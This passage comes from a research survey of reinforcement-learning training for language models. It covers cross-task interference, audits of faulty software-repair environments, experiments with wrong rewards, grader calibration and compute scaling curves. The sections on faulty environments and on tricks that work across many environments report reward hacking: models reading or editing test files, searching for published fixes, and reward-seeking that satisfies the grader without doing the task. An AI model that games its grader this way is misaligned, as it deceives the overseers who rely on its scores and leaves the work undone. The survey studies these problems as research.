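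The effects of training in single environments also don't predict the effects of combining them. Training in ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7, while the opposite order raised it to 76.3. BabyAI has only 90 test tasks, and each figure apparently comes from one training run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be sampling error in the test.

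### Easy problems that crowd out hard ones

Interference can also occur within a single domain. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and measured how often a single attempt succeeds and how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. The second measure shows how many problems the model can still solve.

On the Minerva benchmark, the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on a single attempt rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but stopped solving some that it had solved only rarely.

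Their explanation begins with how one update affects another problem. To a first approximation, an update on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ by

η K A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If K is negative, rewarding one correct answer makes the other less likely. Problems that the model often solves supply most of the successful rollouts and so have the most influence. Problems it rarely solves supply few, and once their correct answers become too rare to sample, the model gets no signal to bring them back.

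During training, correct solutions written by the original model became steadily less likely. That alone doesn't prove harm, since the model could have switched to other correct solutions, but the evidence is clearer on Minerva. The original model solved some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Training favoured ordinary language because it worked better on the training problems, but code had worked better on Minerva.

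Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the original model's answers. Single-attempt success on Minerva was about the same, at 30.4%, but success within 256 attempts rose to 71.7%. This supports their explanation, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the choice of problems from that of the penalty.

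In 2019, Schaul and colleagues described "ray interference", in which an agent learning several things at once improves at some while getting worse at others. They proposed it as one cause of plateaus in reinforcement learning.

### The number of tasks or the choice of tasks

Across these studies, larger mixtures did not do worse relative to specialists, which suggests that the number of domains is not the main cause of interference. The five-domain model in *To Mix or To Merge* beat its specialists by 1.0 point on average. The four-domain models of Ding and colleagues and *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* fell short of theirs by 1.6 and 2.2 points, and Cai and colleagues found a persistent shortfall with only mathematics and chat. The studies differ in models, data and length of training, so this evidence is only tentative.

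Cai's team also ran a small test within one study, adding instruction following to the Llama mixture while training as much as before on the other two domains. The mathematics score rose from 34.1 to 35.0 and the chat score fell from 23.4 to 22.9, so the third domain did almost no harm to the first two.

The choice of tasks has much larger effects than the number of tasks. In the agent experiments, training in a single other environment could raise or lower a WebShop score by 18 points. Mathematics and coding usually help each other, while mathematics and chat call for different amounts of randomness and use different kinds of reward. How the model receives a task also matters, as the six environments in text and images showed. None of this rules out an effect from the number of tasks, but these experiments are too small to reveal a gradual one.

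### Larger models

A larger model might have less interference between tasks because it has more parameters in which to keep them apart. There is a precedent in multilingual models. Conneau and colleagues (2020) trained models of fixed size on growing sets of languages. Adding languages at first improved performance on those with little training text, but beyond a certain number of languages, overall performance fell. Making the model larger reduced this decline.

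*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) finds a similar advantage for larger models in ordinary language modelling. The average cosine between the gradient from unrelated text and the direction needed for a rare task was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and close to zero in one with 1 billion. This comparison covers one set of neurons and doesn't involve reinforcement learning.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. In the agent experiments, 7 of 20 cross-environment effects were losses at 3 billion parameters, compared with 5 of 20 at 7 billion. The average gain was nearly the same at both sizes, but the worst loss was 18.3 points in the larger model and 8.7 in the smaller one.

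Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more of the problems within their reach. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more than the 1.5-billion-parameter one on three of four benchmarks, but it gained on the fourth, and its average loss was slightly smaller (3.9 points versus 4.5). Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem on those is worth more than three points.

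These models are all small compared with those of leading developers, and none of the studies varies model size and number of environments together. Interference may well be weaker in larger models, but the reinforcement-learning experiments don't establish this.

### From a few domains to hundreds of environments

Experiments with two to six domains can show that interference happens and which pairs of domains cause it. They also show that mixing domains doesn't always do harm, since a model trained on five domains matched specialists trained on each domain alone, with less training in each. Variety therefore doesn't automatically cause a sharp decline in a large pool of environments.

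These experiments can't show whether many slight conflicts add up in a large pool, as the gradient formula allows. If 159 environments each lowered the score on the same other environment by 0.1 points, and the effects added, that environment would lose about 16 points. This is about two-thirds of the 24-point drop on the reference environments in the visual experiment. But none of the experiments here could detect a 0.1-point effect between two environments, because sampling error alone is often a point or more.

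Testing every pair more precisely wouldn't settle the question either, because a combination can behave differently from its parts, as the combination of ALFWorld and WebShop did. A domain in these studies also isn't the same as an environment. The mathematics domain in *To Mix or To Merge* has 22,056 tasks but essentially one set of rules, so five domains may have less varied rules than a pool of 20 games.

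A better test would draw several random pools at each size, say 20, 40, 80 and 160 environments. Every pool would contain the same reference set, and every environment would get equal practice. If interference grows with the number of environments, scores on the reference set should fall in nearly all the larger pools. If a few bad combinations cause the decline, scores should vary widely between pools of the same size.

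## Faulty environments: audits, interviews and experiments with wrong rewards

Enlarging the pool can also do harm if some of the added environments are faulty. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes how a company that hosts infrastructure for training models audited public software-repair tasks. The audit used two checks, neither of which requires a model.

### Two checks on public software tasks

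The reference-solution check applies the original programmers' fix and runs the tests, which should pass. The no-edit check runs the same tests on the unchanged code, where they should fail. Prime Intellect retried failed reference solutions up to ten times in fresh sandboxes. This separates tests that always fail from flaky ones, which pass or fail by chance.

| Collection | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
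|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Prime Intellect probably excluded some sound tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, because it dropped whole programming languages where most of the container images didn't work. The last figure therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the dataset's tasks are broken.

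The number of languages explains these differences better than size alone, since Multi-SWE is about as large as R2E-Gym but lost half its tasks. Scale-SWE contains only Python, Multi-SWE covers seven languages and SWE-rebench-V2 covers 20. Each language has its own build tools and test-result format, so more can go wrong. Five collections from different research groups are limited evidence, but they suggest that a developer who adds variety to a pool of tasks may also add more broken ones.

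The faults differ in how much harm they do under GRPO. If the reference solution fails, every rollout usually fails too, so the task gives no gradient and the only loss is compute. A task that passes with no edits can teach the model to make no edits, because doing nothing earns the full reward while an attempt that breaks something earns none. Flaky tests are the hardest fault to detect from success rates. If a test passes at random half the time, nearly every group of rollouts contains both passes and failures, so the task appears to have ideal difficulty even though its rewards don't depend on the model's work.

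Both checks miss a common fault, which is tests that reject correct solutions. The tests usually come from the same code change as the reference solution, and many of them check incidental details, such as the wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that fixes the bug in a different but equally correct way fails. The reference solution passes by definition, so rerunning the tests on it will not expose the problem. Prime Intellect gives no estimate of how common such tests are.

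The checks also miss leaks. Nearly all of R2E-Gym passed, yet its original containers leave the grading tests where an agent can read them. Prime Intellect's version hides the tests until scoring, but the company has still seen models hack the reward in its own training runs. It grades in the sandbox where the agent works, which leaves openings such as test files that the agent can edit. The company plans to move grading to a separate sandbox, as Amazon already does.

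In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 45,320 Python environments from about 572,000 proposed code changes. All the environments had passed testing, and a language model had read the test logs for signs of a fake pass. After sampling attempts at the tasks, the researchers still removed about 80% of the environments, keeping only about 9,000. They consider one of their examples unsolvable because the issue calls for a full commit hash (the code that identifies a version of the software), while the test uses only the first seven characters. In another, the issue names the file and the text to change, which leaves almost nothing to learn. The 80% cut isn't a fault rate, because the filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones.

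### What people who build environments report

People who make and buy environments consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking is the most important mark of quality. One researcher described models that searched for a published solution or looked at later versions of the repository, which contain the fix. A founder of an environment company said that a grader needs many rounds of repair before it is robust. Reward hacking remained the top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

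Quality also becomes harder to maintain as production grows. One founder called this the main bottleneck and said finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried that contractors secretly use language models to write the tasks. Another complained that hastily generated copies of websites are so buggy that many environments built on them are useless.

Interviewees also wanted a range of difficulty. One suggested mixing tasks that the model never solves with tasks it solves 5% and 30% of the time, since the model can learn to solve the hardest ones during training. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. But a task that the model never solves may be impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

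A faulty environment can mislead a model even when the grader works. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on experience with reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and describes a simulated sales database that returns old records when it is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on those records, gets a low reward and gradually learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W's rule of thumb, based on experience rather than measurement, is that if the environment itself fails in more than 5% of attempts, the developer should repair it before blaming the model.

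Interviews can't establish how often environments fail or how much harm each failure does. Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and received written answers from nine others. They don't report failure rates for small and large pools of environments. Several interviewees sell environments, so they benefit if buyers believe that quality is hard to achieve and worth paying for.

### Training with deliberately wrong rewards

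Experiments can measure how much wrong rewards hurt training by making a known share of them wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did this with 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of rollouts with probability p, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. With correct rewards, Qwen3 8B scored 89.0 late in training, on a scale where 100 means passing every test. It lost less than 1 point with up to 20% of groups reversed and 2.0 points with 30%. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

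These averages are less reassuring than they look, because they come from three to six runs per setting and only 90 test problems. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing every result in a group is also an unusually mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage, so on average the advantages keep their pattern but are multiplied by 1 − 2p. If every rollout in a group fails, reversing the results makes them all successes, and the group still gives no gradient. Independent errors, however, can create a false signal in such a group. If all 16 rollouts fail and each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is an 81% chance that at least one failure counts as a success, and a lone false success receives a large advantage.

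Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of error, all at a rate of 10%. These are the scores at the end of training:

| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct rewards) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results in a group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results across a group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All results for one rollout | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Each result separately | 85.2 | 86.4 |

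Errors that affected rollouts separately lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, while errors shared by a whole group lowered them by at most 1.5. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain.

The researchers also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score during training was 90.0 with the real tests, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter grader. The smaller grader's loss of almost 20 points is far larger than the loss from reversing 30% of groups at random.

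Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong reference answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. With half the answers wrong, five refinements of GRPO did no better than the plain version, and all scored more than 3% below a model trained on correct answers.

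Zhu and Kang were partly replying to Shao and colleagues (2025), who had trained the same model on supposedly wrong answers and come within 5% of the result with correct ones. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had rejected a correct answer written in a different form. A full recheck removed 16.4% of the dataset. After that, a model trained only on wrong answers did about as well as one rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box.

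Accidental human errors do similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected by hand 372 (62%) of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query. Across five models, accuracy was 5 to 12% lower after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones.

### Why the noise experiments disagree

The two studies hardly disagree at low error rates. A loss of 1.5% at a 10% error rate would fall well within the confidence intervals that Plesner and colleagues found at 5% and 20%. The teams differ in emphasis, with one stressing that the average loss is small and the other that it exists and grows.

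At higher error rates, the main difference is whether the errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so over a whole run a right answer still earned more than a wrong one. A wrong reference answer stays wrong and rewards the same mistake every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers had also come from the untrained model, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers while its real accuracy suffered, which is typical when a model can exploit its grader.

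The effect of a given error rate also depends on the type of error. If half of all rewards are reversed at random, they carry no information about which attempts are right, but if half of the reference answers are wrong, correct work still earns rewards on the other problems. This is why Zhu and Kang's model lost only about 3% at a 50% error rate, while Plesner and colleagues saw a large drop at 40%.

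Improvement over the untrained model is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that can already solve many problems but formats its answers badly will improve under almost any reward that favours the right format. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than it had before training. Random errors seem less destructive by this measure. With rewards reversed in 40% of groups, the model of Plesner and colleagues became less reliable on a single attempt, but within 16 attempts it solved as many problems as the one trained on correct rewards.

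Experiments in which the errors stay the same are more relevant to a growing pool of environments, because a bad test or a wrong reference answer will usually give the same wrong reward every time the task comes up, until somebody repairs it.

### Graders that pick well but train badly

A grader that is good at choosing among several attempts can still ruin a training run when it supplies the reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models as graders for software repair. Using them to pick the most promising of several attempts raised the success rate by 4.7 points with the first grader and 4.5 with the second. When their scores were used as rewards, training improved smoothly with the first grader but became unstable and collapsed with the second.

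Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, while training uses all the scores. Suppose a grader gives two successful attempts 0.9 and 0.2, and two failed attempts 0.5 and 0.4. The highest score belongs to a success, so picking the top score works. But if training uses these scores as rewards and compares each with their mean of 0.5, it discourages the second success more than either failure.

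Shum and colleagues measured this with two further statistics. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.764 for the good grader and 0.669 for the bad one, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration error, the average gap between a grader's score and the actual share of successes at that score, was 0.077 for the good grader and 0.210 for the bad one. Because the bad grader was worse on both, the comparison can't show which property matters more.

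They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with rewards from four sources and tested it on benchmarks other than their main one. Success rates, in percent, were:

| Source of reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and a good model grader | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Good model grader only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
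| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model grader | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The model trained with the poor grader scored 37 to 50% lower than the one trained on tests alone, and it did worse on every benchmark. On the main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, training on tests alone gave 51.8% and the combination gave 54.8%. Training on tests alone also levelled off early, which Shum and colleagues attribute to all-or-nothing rewards and unreliable tests. Richer rewards therefore raised the plateau without any new environments.

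Good calibration takes a lot of data. A grader trained on 500 labelled attempts had a calibration error of 0.481, compared with 0.067 for one trained on 100,000. Labelled attempts are likely to be scarce when a developer expands into a new field, so the newest environments in a pool may have the least reliable graders.

### Tricks that work in many environments

When training environments are varied, the most dangerous tricks are those that work in many of them. In a framework from Apollo Research, van der Weij and colleagues predict that at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that succeed across environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will accept and produces it, whether or not doing so accomplishes the task.

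For example, suppose a fixed budget of 7,680 samples is split evenly across environments, and a trick earns reward in one environment out of ten. With 20 environments, a skill useful in only one of them would get 384 samples, while the trick could earn reward in 768. With 160 environments, the skill would get only 48 samples and the trick still 768. The ratio grows from 2:1 to 16:1, although the share of faulty environments hasn't changed. Even so, variety does harm only if training reinforces such tricks more than useful general skills.

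In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking takes over is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold drop in the frequency of reward-seeking before training therefore multiplies the variety needed for it to take over by a roughly constant factor.

A trick that works in one environment can work in others because environments share code. Prime Intellect, for example, put 23 collections of tasks behind one interface. A flaw in the shared code could expose thousands of tasks to the same trick, though a single repair could also fix them all.

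Experiments on language models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach a model that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or some other authority wanted another. Versions from later in a reinforcement-learning run more often chose what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt by a participant in a training course, did not find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both experiments compared stages of training rather than pools of environments that differed in variety, so neither directly tests the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues.

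### Adding many poor tasks to a few good ones

Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks with a signal factor of 0.95, which is one minus the grader's two error rates, and adds 4,000 cheaper tasks with a factor of 0.3. If every task gets the same number of rollouts, the average factor is

(1,000 × 0.95 + 4,000 × 0.3) / 5,000 = 0.43

Under a fixed budget, each rollout now carries less than half as much signal as before. For the larger pool to match the old one, a unit of signal from the new tasks would have to be about 3.2 times as useful as one from the old tasks. That could happen if the new tasks teach something the old ones don't, but it is unlikely if they teach the same things.

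With five times the rollouts, the larger pool provides about 2.3 times the total signal. The calculation covers only random errors, which make the expansion inefficient rather than harmful.

The value of an audit depends on how the faults are distributed. An average factor of 0.3 could mean that all 4,000 new graders are poor, or that about 1,260 of the new tasks are as good as the old ones and the rest carry no signal. In the second case, removing the useless tasks would keep all the signal and save 55% of the rollouts. Prime Intellect's checks work well in that case, but they would help little if all the graders are poor.

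### Whether falling quality has caused a falling curve

None of these studies shows both that quality falls as a pool grows and that performance falls as a result. Prime Intellect measured quality but didn't compare training on the original collections with training on the cleaned ones. The noise experiments changed reward quality but kept the set of problems the same.

Fu and colleagues report that training on their filtered environments is more efficient than training on the full set. But they used supervised fine-tuning, where a bad environment supplies a bad example to imitate rather than a wrong reward. Performance also kept rising as they added more filtered data, so their results support careful selection but don't show a peak.

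In reinforcement learning, the closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that performance declined when synthetic environments replaced real ones in a pool of constant size. This shows that a worse mixture can lower performance, but not that larger pools tend to have worse mixtures.

Faulty graders might explain the steep fall in the visual experiment, but their effect would have to be indirect. The 20 reference environments had the same graders in every run, so wrong rewards in the added environments could lower scores on those 20 only by changing the model in ways that carried over, such as teaching it to guess instead of reading the image.

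## How performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute

A developer can train for longer on the same tasks instead of adding environments. Researchers have fitted two simple curves to the results, one in which performance rises towards a ceiling and another in which it rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. The two are hard to tell apart over the amounts of compute most researchers can afford, and neither can describe performance that peaks and then falls.

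### Two curves for the same data

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on training, and R(C) is the average success rate on test problems at that point. R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀. A larger B makes the curve steeper. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, but only 9 times if B is 2.

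The alternative is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis:

R(C) = R₀ + b log₁₀(C / C_ref)

The slope b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score R₀.

Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 10,000 units of compute and a steepness of 1. The last column extends a straight line through the first three points.

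| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.727 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.600 | 0.891 |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 units, the curves differ by at most 2.2 percentage points, which is about the sampling error of a test with 500 problems. At 1,000,000 units they differ by 13 points. After two more tenfold increases, the line passes 100%, so the linear trend can't continue indefinitely.

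### More than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, so more compute meant more passes over the same problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 updates.

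The study that introduced the ScaleRL training recipe had three stages. The researchers first compared design choices one at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Finally, they trained with larger batches, longer answers, a larger model and a second domain, using up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

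For the longest run, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the first 1,500, when scores rise unusually fast. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and results up to 100,000 GPU-hours stayed close to the curve. A power law, the usual choice for the earlier text-prediction phase of training, did much worse. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data, and 0.74 when the first 5,000 GPU-hours were excluded.

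Doubling the compute was a fairly easy test, however, because on the fitted curve the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and reached 98% by 100,000. The test confirmed that performance was levelling off at the predicted ceiling. Predicting that ceiling from the first few thousand GPU-hours would be harder.

### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

Khatri and colleagues fitted these values to their larger runs:

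| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 768 rollouts per update | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 rollouts per update | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Mathematics and code, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
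| Mathematics and code, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

Three repeated runs gave performance ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model each raised the ceiling by more than that. The larger model also outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Early results can lead a developer to choose the worse setting. The long-answer run has a higher ceiling than the standard run, but after 5,000 GPU-hours it had made only 18% of its total gain, compared with 79% for the standard run.

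Some technical details mattered as much as the batch size. The program that generates rollouts and the program that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same words. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of formula for turning advantages into updates also made a large difference, but the method of averaging over rollouts and the scaling of advantages mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

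Whether a training choice affects the ceiling or only the speed can depend on the rest of the setup. When Khatri and colleagues reversed individual choices within ScaleRL, every version had about the same ceiling, even the one with less precise arithmetic. A fitted ceiling therefore applies to a particular combination of model, training method and problems, and changing any of them may change the ceiling.

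The fits also describe only runs that stayed stable. The comparison run with ordinary GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its answers hit the length limit. When 10 to 15% of answers hit the limit, performance typically fell and didn't recover unless the researchers intervened. These runs used a fixed set of problems, so they confirm that long training can cause a decline without new environments.

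### Mathematics and code together

Khatri and colleagues came closest to enlarging the pool of environments in their joint run on mathematics and code. Adding code changed the ceiling for mathematics from 0.610 to 0.595, within the margin of error. The midpoint for mathematics rose by only 14%, although some of the compute now went to code. Code training probably helped with mathematics, or at least did it little harm.

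Performance in mathematics and code improved at very different rates. Reaching 90% of the total gain took about 8.5 times as much compute as reaching 10% in mathematics, and 56 times as much in code. A single curve fitted to the average would not show this difference. In a pool of hundreds of environments, the average could rise smoothly even if performance had reached its ceiling in some and barely begun to improve in others.

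Later points in both domains stayed close to the fitted curves. This is encouraging for mixed training, but the evidence comes from one run with two domains, and Khatri and colleagues call their results on mixtures preliminary.

### Model size and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied how these gains depend on model size. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the failure rate L, which is one minus the success rate, to

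log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level. The exponent k(N) measures how efficiently a model learns. If k were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 21% of the remaining failures. A success rate of 50% would rise to 60%, then 68%, then 75%. This law is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, and it has no ceiling below 100%.

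Larger models learned more efficiently, but with diminishing returns:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

K_max is the highest possible learning efficiency, and N₀ is the number of parameters at which a model reaches half of it. Efficiency gains slowed noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because each update took less compute, so it could make more of them. Tan and colleagues accurately predicted the largest model's learning efficiency from the smaller models alone. The same law fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

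The study also varied the number of distinct problems while keeping the total number of training samples fixed, so smaller sets of problems were repeated more times. Performance on new problems did not drop significantly with up to 25 repetitions, but at 100 the model was clearly overfitting. So when all the tasks are mathematics problems, most of the training samples can be repeats without much loss.

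Repeated practice can take the place of new problems of the same kind, but it doesn't teach a model the rules of an unfamiliar environment. Training on mathematics barely improved Tan and colleagues' models on code or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Testing the curves on later training

A curve's good fit to past results is weak evidence that it will predict later ones. Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute as in the first 200.

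The laws fitted about equally well over the first 200 updates. After that, the mathematics-only model stayed close to the straight line, while the mixed model's performance levelled off. The S-shaped curve better predicted the mixed model's average score and its scores on several mathematics and planning tests, all of which the straight line increasingly overestimated as training continued.

At update 200, the mixed model was ahead of the mathematics-only model on all five benchmarks used for the curves. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 46.2% and the mathematics-only model scored 33.1%. The mixed model may have levelled off because it had climbed faster and was closer to its ceiling, rather than because the coding problems interfered. With one run for each mixture, the experiment can't show which mixture would be better after much longer training.

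The fitted ceilings were also unreliable. For the mathematics-only model on a coding test, the fit gave a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times the length of the run. For the mixed model on the same test, the ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in updates. Both fits used the same scores, so the difference came entirely from the choice of unit. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values don't establish long-run ceilings.

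*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem by not estimating a ceiling. Its runs were too short to determine one, so the researchers fitted only the part of the curve where performance was still rising steadily. They also found that slopes measured very early in training or close to the ceiling tend to be smaller and harder to predict.

Testing fitted curves at much higher compute would make them easier to tell apart. In the worked example above, the two curves differ by only about 3 points when extrapolated from 100,000 units to 200,000, but by 13 points when extrapolated to 1 million. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that prediction is the main purpose of a scaling law, and tests its own at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting.

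### Curves from leading developers

Large developers have mostly reported log-linear growth. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the success rate on training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training updates. So did the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which suggests the model became more reliable without losing its range of solutions. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training data, although Meta doesn't describe that rise as log-linear.

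The number of updates is an imperfect measure of compute because rollouts often get longer during training, so each update takes more compute. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, switching between updates and compute changed the fitted slopes and ceilings but not the overall pattern.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a long run. Its model, which has a trillion parameters with 35 billion active at a time, improved roughly in a straight line over thousands of updates. That line joins several separate runs, because training sometimes collapsed and performance dropped suddenly. The developers then fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on successful rollouts from the failed run and continued reinforcement learning from there. Going back to a point just before the collapse often didn't work, because the damage had begun many updates earlier.

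The developers also switched to newer base models along the way and raised the length limit on answers in stages, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, longer answers raised the performance ceiling, so each increase could have kept the line straight after the previous setup began to level off. The graph is good evidence that a well-funded team can keep improving a model for a long time, but it doesn't show what more compute would do with everything else unchanged.

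Microsoft AI also reports that adding mathematics, science and competitive-programming problems to its training run for agents made training more stable and improved software engineering and tool use. The agent tasks neither helped nor harmed performance on the added problems. The company still trained three separate specialist models, for technical reasoning, agent work, and helpfulness and safety, and combined them afterwards.

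Meta said that for a later release it greatly increased training compute on coding and also made its environments more diverse (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Because both changed at once, outsiders can't tell from the new model's improvement how much each contributed.

### How expensive the gains are

Even if performance follows a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, each further gain requires ten times as much compute as the one before. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) compared this requirement with the one for inference compute, which a model uses when it answers a question and can increase by reasoning for longer.

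Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, started from two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on the AIME competition as compute grows a hundredfold. With more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. With more reinforcement-learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The second slope is about half the first, so the 60-point gain that took two tenfold increases in inference compute would take about four in reinforcement-learning compute, a 10,000-fold increase.

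A graph for OpenAI's next model, o3, showed a similar result, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. The two results aren't wholly independent, since they come from the same company's models and two versions of the same competition.

Early increases in reinforcement-learning compute were cheap because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of total training cost. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the earlier text-prediction phase. Once the two phases cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that the period of cheap gains is nearly over.

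Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. The figure rests on slopes read from a few points on graphs whose compute axes originally had no numbers. Ord partly answers this with a later version of the o1 graphs that labels the relative amounts of compute and confirms the hundredfold range, but the small number of points and models remains a weakness.

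Epoch AI also argues that training has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. In much smaller experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as ordinary GRPO per tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI attributes much of the likely progress to better and more diverse environments, but does not measure their effect.

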